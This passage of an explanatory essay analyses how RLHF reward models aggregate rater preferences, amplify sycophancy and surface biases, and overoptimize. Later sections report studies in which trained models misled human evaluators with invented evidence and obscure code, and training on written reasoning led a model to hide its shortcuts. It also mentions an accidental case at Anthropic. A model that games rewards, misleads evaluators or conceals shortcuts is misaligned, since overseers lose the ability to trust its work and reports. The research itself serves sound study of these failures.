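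The protection is weaker when paid raters write the prompts themselves, as they did for some of Anthropic's early training data. A rater's messages can reveal their opinions, and the same rater then chooses between the replies. Ordinary users are in a similar position, but the model may also have months of stored notes about them.

Hiding the rater does not remove preferences that most raters share. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people chose the more agreeable of two replies, minus how often they chose the less agreeable one:

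| Data | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers in the role of users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Real users favoured agreement most strongly where it was least appropriate, while the recruited raters in five countries slightly preferred pushback. The crowd workers favoured agreement even more than real users did overall, so paying raters does not by itself remove the preference. The three sets also differ in their questions, replies and instructions to raters. A fairer comparison would show the same pairs of replies to the people who asked the questions and to strangers.

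## How a reward model turns disagreement into one score

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use bullet points. Half always choose the bullets, and half always choose the plain text.

Bullets then win 50% of the comparisons, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model learns a gap of zero between the two scores. If 60% of raters like bullets, the gap has to be large enough to give a 60% chance:

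gap = ln(share choosing bullets / share choosing plain text)

ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.41

The reward model would learn the same gap of 0.41 if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose bullets six times in ten. Similarly, a gap of zero could mean that nobody cares about bullets or that half the raters love them and half hate them. Developers could tell these cases apart by checking which rater made each choice, but standard training ignores the raters' identities.

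### How training enlarges a small majority

In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies the odds of bullets by e^(β × gap), where β is the strength of training. If the starting model used bullets in half its answers and β is 5, the steps are:

starting odds = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

multiplier = e^(5 × 0.405) = 1.5^5 = 7.59

new share = 7.59 / (1 + 7.59) = 88%

The table shows how often the trained model would use bullets at different strengths.

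| Raters who prefer bullets | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |

At a strength of 1, the model uses bullets exactly as often as raters chose them. At higher strengths, it uses the majority's preferred format more often than raters chose it, and the 40% who prefer plain text see it in only 12% of answers. If raters are evenly split, the model uses each format equally often at any strength, however strongly each side feels.

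The result also depends on the starting model. If it used bullets in 10% of its answers, the same training would raise that share to 46%. A starting share of 1% would rise to 7%. If the model never used bullets, the ideal solution would not introduce them, because that solution only changes how often the model gives answers it could already write.

### Borda count and hidden context

Real answers differ in more than one way, and so do raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, mood and understanding of the instructions. They proved that standard preference learning combines these hidden differences using Borda count, a voting rule.

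An answer's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 74.5% |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 24.5% |

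The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C in the data, A would have come first. The theorem assumes that developers compare every pair of answers equally often. When they don't, an answer's score can also depend on which other answers they compared it with.

Raters can exploit this rule too. If the 51% pretended to prefer C to B, the counts would be 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, and their favourite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A paid rater has little reason to do this, but an organized group of users might.

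Borda count also ignores how much an answer matters to each person. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users find this information a slight nuisance, costing each of them 1 point of value, and that it is worth 20 points to each of the other 20%. Then:

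average benefit of including it = 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points

learned gap = ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39

Mentioning the grant helps users on average, but the reward model gives it a negative score. At a strength of 5, a chatbot that used to mention the grant in half its answers would mention it in about one in a thousand. The reward model cannot learn about the 20 points, because a rater who needs the grant gets one vote per comparison, like every other rater.

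Ignoring how strongly people feel is not always a mistake, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if the hidden differences act like random errors that are independent for each answer and have the same spread. A rater's passing moods might meet this condition, but differences in income do not, because they affect some answers much more than others.

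### Keeping some of the disagreement

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose in the same paper a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one part and the more harmless answer in the other. The model's input did not include which instruction a rater had followed.

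They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts. The more successful version of the new model did so for 13% when they scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalizes answers that divide raters. Its accuracy at recognizing helpful answers was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. When they used the middle of the range instead, it preferred the harmful answer for 32% of the prompts, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

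Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, go further by learning a set of reward functions. Their method goes through the raters' comparisons one at a time in random order, discarding the candidate functions that get each comparison wrong unless all the remaining ones do. Different orders favour different groups of raters, so repeating the process tends to keep a function for each group. A developer still has to decide which function to use for which user. Matching functions to users would protect minority tastes, but it would also let a model tailor its answers to each group, as happened when Williams and colleagues trained models on gameable users.

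### A formula for any feature

The bullet example is a special case of a theorem by Shapira and colleagues. It applies to any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length, its tone or whether it agrees with the user:

change in the feature = covariance(feature, e^(β × score)) / average of e^(β × score)

The covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers to one prompt. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have larger values of e^(β × score), which is the weight that training gives them. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

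change = p × (1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / W

where p is the share of starting answers with the feature, W₁ and W₀ are the average weights with and without it, and W is the overall average weight. For bullets, p is 0.5, W₁ is 7.59, W₀ is 1 and W is 4.30. The change is 0.25 × 6.59 / 4.30, or 0.38, which takes the share from 50% to 88% as before.

The formula does not depend on why a feature correlates with high scores. If raters like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to have bullets, training will make bullets more common even if no rater cares about them. The same mechanism increases accuracy wherever accurate answers score well.

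When training is weak, agreement with users' false beliefs increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and decreases if they score lower. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition. Strong training can reverse the direction of the change because each answer's weight grows exponentially with its score, so a few very high scores come to dominate.

Suppose half the starting answers agree with the user's mistake, and all of them score 1. The other half correct it, and nine in ten of those score 0 while one in ten scores 3. Correcting answers average 0.3, so weak training favours agreement. At a strength of 0.5, the share of answers that agree rises from 50% to 55%. At a strength of 2, the few excellent corrections outweigh all the other answers combined, and the share that agree falls to 15%. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could have the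 opposite effect.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule:

change in the feature = N × covariance(feature, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. When N is 10, an answer at the 50th percentile has a weight of 0.5^9, or 0.002, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.99^9, or 0.91. How common the feature is among the highest-scoring answers therefore matters most.

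### From raters' bias to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues traced the gap in scores back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can show a preference for agreement, so for each such pair they converted the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer to log-odds, then averaged the results. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes raters' choices correctly, this average equals the gap between the mean scores of the two kinds of answer. If the formula fits poorly, it is still possible to predict which kind has the higher mean score when the raters' bias is large compared with the formula's errors.

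Because the average uses log-odds, agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower mean score than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the tenth has a 1% chance. Agreeing answers win 54% of the time, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak training would slightly reduce agreement.

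Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that shared mistakes make reward models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

Their experiments instead measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, or challenges the model's reply with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

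For about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest. Part of the gap may come from style. The instructions to support the user could also have made the answers warmer or more assertive in tone, and the experiment did not control for tone or length.

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. They used the same reward model to divide the prompts and to choose the answers, so the result is stronger evidence about the predicted mechanism than about human raters. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

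### A penalty for agreement

The paper's proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected score = score − λ

λ = (1/β) × ln(W₁ / W₀), or zero if that is negative

W₁ and W₀ are now the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If agreement had the same numbers as bullets in the earlier example, λ would be (1/5) × ln 7.59, or 0.41, and agreement would return to 50%. This correction gives the model closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among models no more sycophantic than the starting model. It does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

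To apply the penalty, a developer needs a way to recognize false beliefs and detect when an answer agrees with them. Such a detector is itself a judge, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that training could exploit its errors, for instance by producing answers that endorse a false belief too subtly for it to detect. They did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. To correct for style in the same way, a developer would need a separate detector and penalty for each stylistic feature, and would have to decide how much of that feature people really want.

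### When scores rise and quality falls

So far we have assumed that the reward model predicts raters' preferences correctly. Real reward models learn from limited data and make errors of their own. As an AI is trained to give answers that score well, the score can keep rising after the answers' true quality has started to fall. Researchers call this reward overoptimization.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human verdicts were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. When they then optimized language models against a small reward model, the score from the gold model first rose and then fell.

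For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the distance from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a / 2b and declines after that. Gao and colleagues fitted it with N up to 1,000 and then successfully predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve that also peaked. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked only like stopping early, although they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

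The winner's curse described earlier does not explain the fall, because true quality would still rise with N if the errors were independent and bell-shaped. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must either have a different distribution or include more than independent noise. For example, a reward model might be most wrong about unusual answers, which its training data hardly covered and strong optimization makes common.

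*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that optimizing for scores that contain errors can make quality rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answers that optimization makes more common.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar covariance formula to show how strongly training can magnify an error. If the reward model overrates one answer by one point, that answer's odds against a correctly scored one rise by an extra factor of e^β, which is 2.7 at a strength of β = 1 and 148 at β = 5.

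### Recent measurements

Newer experiments show the same divergence when the score comes from written criteria, or rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions, and its true score, measured on a separate health test, peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and had fallen by step 600. The score used as the reward kept rising after the peak, to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

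In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points after training on an imperfect reward. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed the other way. Meanwhile, its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The paper's title describes the behaviour as "strategic abstention", which suggests that the model often avoided answering rather than arguing for a wrong answer.

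More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they found the N that gave the best true quality. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted distance from the starting model. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this quantity from 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data gives about 40% more. The formula fitted the measured gains very well. For the smallest reward model, however, a curve based on ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well. The theory also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting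 point only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

Aouad and colleagues also made the labels noisy, so that 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's true preference. The gains still followed nearly the same pattern. Reward models can therefore learn from very inconsistent choices if the inconsistency is random. But every label came from one gold model with one set of preferences, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when groups of raters want different things or share a bias.

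Developers can also retrain the reward model on human verdicts about the trained model's new answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last.

### Do several reward models help?

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimizing answers for one reward model could fail to improve their scores from another trained on the same data. Since both models learned from the same raters' choices, the gain in such a case comes from peculiarities of the first model.

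Averaging the scores of several reward models, together called an ensemble, makes these peculiarities harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and that they worked best when their members already differed after the first stage of training, before any fine-tuning on raters' choices. But ensembles did not stop models from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reached the same result in theory. As the ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that the members' average score would produce, including any bias in that average.

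When reward models share errors, a group of them is worth fewer independent models, as with raters. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four reward models in their tests were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula given earlier for groups of raters, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of reward models would be worth only about 1.8 independent ones.

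They also proved that disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates confident answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were 2 points better. Only outside evidence, such as a checked solution, can distinguish the two cases. A developer who trusts an answer because all the reward models score it highly may be relying on an error the models share.

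In one experiment, a small language model wrote 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. A perfect judge would have found a correct attempt for 37% of the problems. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10%, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average beat a typical single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not lead to clearly better choices than a plain average.

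### Individual quirks, shared tastes and the reward model's errors

Raters' individual quirks cancel out better when more people rate. Suppose the population is evenly divided on bullets, but only ten people rate, and each always follows the same taste. There is a 75% chance that they will split 6 to 4 or more unevenly. In that case, training at a strength of 5 would take a model that started out using bullets in 50% of its answers to at least 88% or at most 12%, because of who was hired. More comparisons from the same ten people would not correct this. With 1,000 raters, a typical split is about 51.6% to 48.4%, and the same training would move the share only to 58% or 42%.

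A taste that most raters share does not shrink this way. If 60% of the population likes bullet points, a million raters will produce the same gap of 0.41 as a representative thousand, and training will enlarge it just as much. A shared taste for bullet points is harmless, but one for flattery or unearned confidence matters a great deal.

A reward model can make errors that no rater shares. During training, the same reward model gives a precise score to each of the language model's attempts, often over thousands of steps, so the language model can learn to exploit those errors even if the raters' own quirks have cancelled out.

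## Whether training on ratings teaches models to look right instead of being right

A judge may prefer a long solution to an arithmetic problem over a short one because it is correct or because it looks thorough. Researchers can separate these effects by changing only the presentation or only the result. They can make a correct solution wordier without changing its result, so any change in score comes from presentation. They can also make the result wrong while keeping the rest of the wording, which should make a competent judge lower the score a lot.

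A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Someone who knows no arithmetic may have no preference for long solutions and still miss every mistake. A mathematician may catch every mistake and still prefer the neater of two correct solutions. The person who misses mistakes is the more dangerous judge to train on. If a model is right with probability q, and the judge approves right answers at a rate a and wrong answers at a rate f, then

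approval = q × a + (1 − q) × f

Suppose the model is right half the time, and the judge approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Approval is then 60%. If the model becomes right 60% of the time, approval rises to 64%. If it instead makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge approves 60% of them, approval rises to 70% although the model makes as many mistakes as before. The gain in approval from greater accuracy is proportional to the gap between the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers, so there is no gain if the judge can't tell them apart.

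### Length, confidence and agreement

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models for such weaknesses. Four were among the best available, and the fifth was an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. To test for length bias, the researchers had a Llama model write three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

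None of the five models did. When the solutions were similar in length, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance, but it usually chose the correct solution once that solution was padded. It was responding to length rather than correctness, so it would probably have chosen a wrong solution if that one had been padded instead. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and too often chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Writing long answers could therefore raise a model's score with one reward model and lower it with another.

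The bias against hedging was more uniform. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Ideally, a judge would rank direct right answers first, then hedged right ones, then hedged wrong ones, and direct wrong ones last. All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores would encourage a model to state its guesses as facts.

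To measure agreement with the user, the researchers kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion from the user, and the table shows how often each reward model favored it.

| Reward model | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
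| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Even the best of the models abandoned a right answer about a quarter of the time because the user had suggested a wrong one. The AllenAI model, one of the newer four, did so more than half the time.

The reward models' scores also rose or fell slightly when an answer's writing was more typical of one language model than of others. On average, this explained about 1% of the variation in how they ranked answers, but it explained 4% to 16% for some combinations of reward model and language model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects more examples from other studies, including reward models that give higher scores to answers with redundant white space or invented supporting details.

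People and AI judges share some of these biases. Earlier studies found that human evaluators are more likely to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. AI judges also tend to favor longer answers. No study described here measured how all these features affect people, reward models and AI judges using the same answers, so it is hard to say which judge is most easily swayed.

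### When presentation helps the reader

Preferring an answer for a surface feature can be reasonable. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain a warning that the shorter one leaves out. Agreeing with users is correct when they are right. A confident tone is useful if the writer uses it only when likely to be correct. These preferences become errors when they lead the judge to choose a worse answer. Such errors are easy to identify in arithmetic but much harder to identify in advice about a job or a marriage.

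Attempts to remove length bias can make reward models less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Bu and colleagues of two such methods, one that balanced the lengths of answers in the training data and one that gave length a separate part of the reward model. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they also made the reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

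Fein and colleagues' method works inside a trained reward model. The model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. The researchers average these lists for padded solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that stands for padding. The correction removes whatever part of an answer's list lies along that direction:

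corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

Suppose the list has only two numbers, 4 and 3, the padding direction is (1, 0), and the score is half the first number plus the second. The original score is 2 + 3 = 5. The correction sets the first number to zero, which lowers the score to 3.

The corrections reduced the reward models' biases toward long answers and against hedged ones. They had little effect on a general test of reward models, where average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. After the hedging correction, the reward models still preferred direct answers on questions they could judge correctly, but preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

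Removing confidence entirely could also remove useful information. The researchers let each reward model choose a label of low, medium or high confidence, and measured how well the label correlated with whether the model had the right answer. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Half the correction left every model at least as good as before.

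The method did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models resist wrong suggestions without also making them less likely to accept right ones or causing other problems. In these models, the signal that an answer agrees with the user overlaps with signals that it is correct.

### Correcting a leaderboard for style

A leaderboard that fits the Bradley-Terry formula to votes can correct for length by adding a term to it:

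log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + γ × (length of A − length of B)

The number γ, estimated from the votes, measures how much voters favour length. Suppose model A usually writes longer answers than model B and wins 60% of their contests, but only 50% when their answers are equally long. The formula attributes A's entire advantage, 0.41 in log-odds, to length and gives both models the same corrected score.

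Correcting for length is fair if the extra length is padding. If A writes more because it includes steps that B omits, the correction takes away credit that A deserves. Votes alone cannot show which is the case if completeness and length always go together. The same applies to a correction for headings or bullet points.

Fein and colleagues checked their method on 512 prompts using AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares models' answers and the win rate is corrected for length. For each prompt, a reward model chose the best of 64 answers. Removing the padding direction improved the length-corrected win rate for four of the five reward models and reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04.

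They measured this correlation separately for each prompt, because corrections that work across all prompts can fail when a reward model ranks answers to a single prompt. A question about the French Revolution needs a longer answer than one about the boiling point of water. A correction can remove the overall link between length and score while the reward model still gives higher scores to longer answers to the boiling point question.

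On mathematics problems, removing length bias raised the share of chosen answers that were right only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias may therefore have done little harm in these choices, although training a model against the same scores for many steps could magnify it.

Correcting for length can also push training towards other surface features, which is the main concern of *Reward Bias Substitution*. Suppose training can move a model a total distance of 5 units, and the score rewards length and confidence in a ratio of 3 to 4. The score rises most when length increases by 3 units and confidence by 4, since 3² + 4² = 5². If the score no longer rewards length, it rises most when confidence increases by 5. The answers become shorter but more overconfident. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to replace length.

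### When evaluators approve more wrong answers

These experiments test judges but do not show what a model learns from them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models and then asked people to judge the results. They hypothesized that a model trained on approval from fallible judges would learn to convince people that it was right when it was wrong, without anyone intending this.

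In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), and argue for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had attracted the most votes from human readers. The researchers first taught Llama-2-7B to imitate existing arguments, then trained it with reinforcement learning against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena.

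In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

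Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
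|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. False approvals rose by 24.1 points in the reading task with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general one, and 18.3 in programming. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

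The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong option, so the model chose the same answer both times and only its argument changed. This comes close to the ideal test of presentation, with the substance held fixed.

The evaluators did not seem to try less hard. They used all three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

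Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence in its arguments, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it stuck to one option and invented more plausible evidence. When arguing that open access journals would increase publishers' funds, it produced figures for the economic benefit to Britain, the United States and Australia. One evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

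After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, a program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

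Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but their method was not much better than guessing on the models they trained.

### What the critics found in the code

The paper describes its training as a standard form of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They were not sceptical of the general danger, since they had planned to build on the study and Carroll had co-written the experiments on gameable users. But when their first attempts to reproduce the reading result produced models that each chose one letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, they examined the code.

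Neither reward model received the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Each could therefore judge whether an argument sounded plausible but could not check it against the story. In the formula for approval, a and f would then be almost equal, so being right would barely increase approval.

The language model received only the beginning of each story because the code cut the text off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories did not. These are an AI judge's estimates, but GPT-4o chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full story.

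With so little information, the model had almost no way to become more accurate. Suppose it answered every answerable training question correctly and guessed the rest:

0.114 × 100% + 0.886 × 50% = 55.7%

A model that always guessed would score 50%. Training could therefore improve the argument much more easily than the answer, and the reward model had no way to penalize invented evidence.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not take in enough text. They also had the language model reason before answering instead of justifying an answer it had already given, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

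The change of language model and instructions also mattered. When the critics kept those changes but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell while the reward rose, as it had in the original study. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer well, but not the whole difference between the two studies. Chandna and colleagues did not test the new language model and the new instructions separately, but they argue that the original result is fragile whichever was responsible.

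Their new instructions to the reward model also described a system that marks which quotations match the story word for word, which would make inventing quotations a poor strategy. Many real rating tasks have no such check, so the rerun may favour honesty more than ordinary training does.

They did not repeat the human evaluator study, the reading task with the task-specific reward model, or the programming task. They found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. But they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

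### The reply and what remains of the result

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They wanted to know what happens when supervision is weak, and a person with limited time can't check every answer against a long article either. They pointed to earlier studies in which judges had to decide without the full text. They added that widely used training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on very long texts. They still consider the effect unintended because they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception, but they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

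The critics had already objected that the paper does not mention these choices. They also noted that judges in one of the earlier studies had help the reward models lacked, such as verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing debater.

The reply is convincing about the judge but much less so about the advocate. Raters often approve work they cannot fully check, and a reward model that never sees the source is an extreme case of this. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a story has no reason to hide most of the story from it. The model in the experiment could improve almost nothing except its argument, so the experiment cannot show that a model will learn to persuade rather than to be right when it could learn either.

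The human results still support the narrower finding that training against a judge unable to check the facts produced arguments that also misled people who had the full passage but only three minutes to use it. The critique does not affect those people's verdicts. However, the study no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary RLHF on a reading task raises approval without raising accuracy.

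The rerun does not prove the opposite, because it measured accuracy (q) but not how often people approve wrong answers (f), and both can rise together. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly could still defend its wrong answers to the other 28% more persuasively than before. Only a new study with human evaluators would show whether it does.

The programming result is more reliable, because the model saw most problems in full and could have learned to write correct programs. But its reward came from two easy tests rather than a rating, and nobody has rerun the experiment without the length limits. The result is still reasonable evidence that a model trained on superficial checks can learn to pass the similar checks that people perform. More thorough tests would help because they would lower f directly.

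All these models were small by current standards. A more capable model can answer more questions correctly, so it has fewer occasions to bluff, but it may also bluff better on the questions it cannot answer. Neither the study nor its critique establishes which effect is larger.

### When training covers the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. If training also rewards reasoning that looks honest, the model may learn to leave out those signs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from a training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning.

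According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that usually indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% refers to wording, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts may have fallen much less. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, then 100 shortcuts at the start (89 open and 11 silent) would have become 126 at the end (80 open and 46 silent). Open shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones would have quadrupled. A count of suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

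Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training signal, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. The run provides little evidence about how people rate answers, but it suggests that training can make a model's reasoning look more honest without improving its behaviour.

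Developers can also create such pressure without meaning to. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident at the company. After such an accident, a developer who finds no mention of shortcuts in the model's reasoning still has to check the model's work.

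## What happens when persuasion itself is the reward

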